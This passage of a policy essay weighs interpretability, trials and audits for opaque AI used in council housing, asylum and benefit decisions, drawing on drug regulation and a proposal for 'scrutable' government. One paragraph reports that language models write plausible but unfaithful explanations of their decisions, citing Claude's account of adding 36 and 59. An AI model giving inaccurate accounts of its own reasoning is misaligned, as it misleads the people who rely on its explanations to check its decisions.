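The best reply to these concerns is that society already pays for things nobody can explain. Modafinil reached patients because trials showed that it worked, even though its mechanism was unknown. Since 1962, American law has required evidence from well-controlled trials that a drug is effective, but not an explanation of how it works. By this reasoning, an AI system that does well in equally good trials shouldn't have to meet a higher standard.

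The comparison with drugs shows that a blanket rule against opaque systems would be wrong, but it gives much less support to a supplier who wants no conditions, because drug companies face so many. A company has to test a particular substance at stated doses for a stated illness. The regulator sees detailed data, inspects factories and can require further studies. Few buyers of AI get anything comparable, and the same general model may be used for tasks as different as drafting letters and assessing asylum claims.

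Medicine is less strictly controlled than this description suggests, since doctors do prescribe drugs for uses the regulator never approved. But a doctor who does so takes responsibility for one patient at a time, while a ministry that uses a drafting tool on asylum claims could affect thousands of people in a week.

The history of the painkiller Vioxx shows what understanding how a drug works can add to a trial. In 1999, the year Vioxx went on sale, researchers studying how this type of drug works found that it reduced the body's production of a substance that helps prevent clots, and warned that it might endanger the heart. In a trial of about 8,000 people published in 2000, 0.4% of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking another painkiller. Vioxx's maker, Merck, suggested that the other drug had protected people's hearts. A later trial against a placebo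 found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people on Vioxx, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004.

Knowing the mechanism gave researchers an early reason to worry and made Merck's explanation less convincing, but it took a trial to settle the matter. A buyer of AI could use both kinds of evidence in the same way. The council could randomly assign 2,000 housing applications, half to officers working alone and half to officers using the software, and have independent reviewers check all the decisions. If interpretability researchers then found that the model responded strongly to applicants' surnames, the council would know where to look for unfairness that its trial had been too small to detect.

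### Delay, competition and hollow explanations

Negotiating conditions also takes time, and waiting can harm people. If software helped a hospital find 30 more cancers a month, a year spent negotiating access to the model would delay 360 diagnoses. A hospital in that position should probably start with a supervised trial and require records from the first day. The case for starting before access is agreed is weaker when the existing service works tolerably well and the main gain is a smaller wage bill.

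Governments also worry that rivals will get ahead if they wait to understand AI systems before using them. The Federation of American Scientists describes a choice between deploying powerful opaque systems and falling behind. This concern is serious for military AI and for training the most advanced models. It matters little for housing software, because no foreign power gains an advantage if a council takes two more months to agree a contract. The Federation also argues that the rivalry is a reason to pursue interpretability, because commanders and officials will be slow to adopt systems they don't trust.

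A rule that rewards explanations may produce misleading ones. A language model can write a plausible explanation for any decision, including one it made for other reasons, as Claude did when it described how it added 36 and 59. DARPA warns that automated explanations could become "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. If contracts went to the supplier with the best-sounding explanations, companies would train their models to sound convincing. Buyers can reduce this risk by asking for records and repeatable tests instead. If the software gives an applicant's income as the reason for rejecting her, the buyer can change the income and see whether the decision changes.

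Another objection to funding interpretability is that it may help companies build more powerful systems. There is some evidence for this. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier pattern in a text and continue it. The designers of H3, an alternative architecture published in 2022, used a test based on that work to find out what their design lacked. The Federation likewise expects interpretability to help people edit models and design better ones, which it considers a benefit, though someone who wants AI to advance more slowly might disagree. Still, $40 million is unlikely to change the pace of an industry that spends hundreds of billions by much, and much of the research on finding deception or tracing failures would be more useful to inspectors than to designers.

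### Could AI be easier to review than officials?

These arguments mostly treat AI as the opaque part of a decision and the human official as the part people can question. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that government is already hard to understand and that AI could make it clearer. As agencies take on more technical problems, they need more expertise, which makes their decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to follow. Courts have responded by checking procedure, so agencies produce ever longer records. The United States recently took three years to change one number in its air quality rules, and officials had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction.

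Caputo wants government to be "scrutable", meaning that outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. AI could help by searching huge records, explaining technical material in plain language and identifying the assumptions behind a conclusion. Agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact.

He proposes three legal changes:

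- a dossier for each AI system used in an official action, covering its purpose, its versions, and how the agency has tested and monitored it;
- a rule specifying when an update to the system changes policy so much that the agency must go through a new formal process;
- "deference to audit", under which courts would give weight to an agency's decision because it had audited its AI properly, and not merely because its staff were experts.

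He also suggests that better interpretability and oversight might one day show that a system pursued only authorised goals and considered only lawful factors, which nobody can check in a human official. He calls this possibility more speculative.

An auditor can already test whether nationality influences a model's decisions by giving it the same file twice with only the applicant's nationality changed. The model can process each version without any memory of the other, which an official couldn't do, and the auditor can repeat the test on a thousand files. In that respect the model is easier to examine than an official, even though its weights are unreadable. But nobody can certify with current interpretability methods that a model has no improper influences at all. A model also can't be questioned under oath or lose its job, as an official can, so a named person needs to answer for its faults.

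The value of deferring to audits would depend heavily on their quality. Diebold's voting system passed federal testing before California's reviewers found its faults. A court that deferred to an audit as weak as that testing would make a bad system harder to challenge. Caputo wants audits to follow set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, but much would depend on who wrote those standards and who chose the auditor.

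The rule on updates seems easier to apply. Before a benefits agency installs a new version of its model, it could run both versions on the same 10,000 past claims. If the new version rejects 300 claims that the old one accepted, installing it would change the agency's policy in practice, even if the written policy stays the same. The agency can run that comparison only if its contract obliges the supplier to keep the old version working.
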